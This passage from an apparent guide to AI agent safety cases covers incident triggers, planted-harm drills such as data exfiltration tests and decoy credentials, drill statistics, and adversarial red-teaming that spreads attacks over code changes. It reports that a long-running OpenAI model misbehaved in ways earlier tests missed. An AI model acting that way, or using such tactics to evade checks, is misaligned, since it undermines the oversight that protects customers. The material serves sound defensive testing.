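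Unexpected events should also reopen the case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The shop can set a numerical trigger in advance. It expects about nine harmful actions every three months and should catch nearly all of them. If it catches 20, the chance of that many under its assumptions is well below 1%, so *h* is probably too low. Counting caught actions gives a much earlier warning than counting permanent harms, which the shop expects only about once in two years.

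### Drills with planted harmful actions

The gate, the monitor and the backups can each pass their own tests even if the system as a whole fails. At PocketOS, the alarm and the repair were both quick, but there was a delay between them. A drill can find this kind of delay because it follows one harmful action from start to finish.

The shop could run several kinds:

- A tester makes the agent overwrite a dummy customer's record at a random time, without telling the on-call person. The clock stops when someone has confirmed that the old values are back and that a colleague's later edit is still there.
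- The agent tries to email a fake customer list to an outside address that the shop secretly owns, so a miss does no harm.
- In a test copy, a tool labelled reversible also does something irreversible, and the tester records whether anyone notices.
- The tester leaves a decoy credential in a file. It opens nothing, but raises an alarm if the agent uses it.

The number of drills limits how low a failure rate the shop can claim. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 1% of undos fail or come late, it needs 299 successful drills in a row. One drill a day gives only about 90 in three months, and even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.3%, or about 1.3 permanent harms a year. About 120 successes in a row would bring that upper estimate below one harm a year, if the other inputs are right and the drills resemble real accidents.

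Random drills reveal little about adversaries, so testers should search for an action that the shop has misclassified. Finding even one refutes the claim. Barrett and colleagues plan such tests for RobotCorp. Testers would spread an attack over two to five code changes, learn which attempts the checks had rejected, and try again. RobotCorp would also set off a real alarm to measure how long it takes to suspend the agent and to check whether the company withdraws all the affected code. It would also measure how often the alarm goes off for no reason.

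Past failures are also useful tests. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor watching the whole run. Replays show whether a fix works on known failures, so the shop should add each real incident to its drills, but it also needs new attacks.

Barrett and colleagues suggest testing the person who accepts the remaining risk, either by planting an error in the safety case and asking them to find it, or by changing one fact and asking which claims would fail. They haven't tried these tests on anyone yet. For the shop, someone could change *l* from 1% to 10% and see whether the owner notices that the top claim no longer holds.
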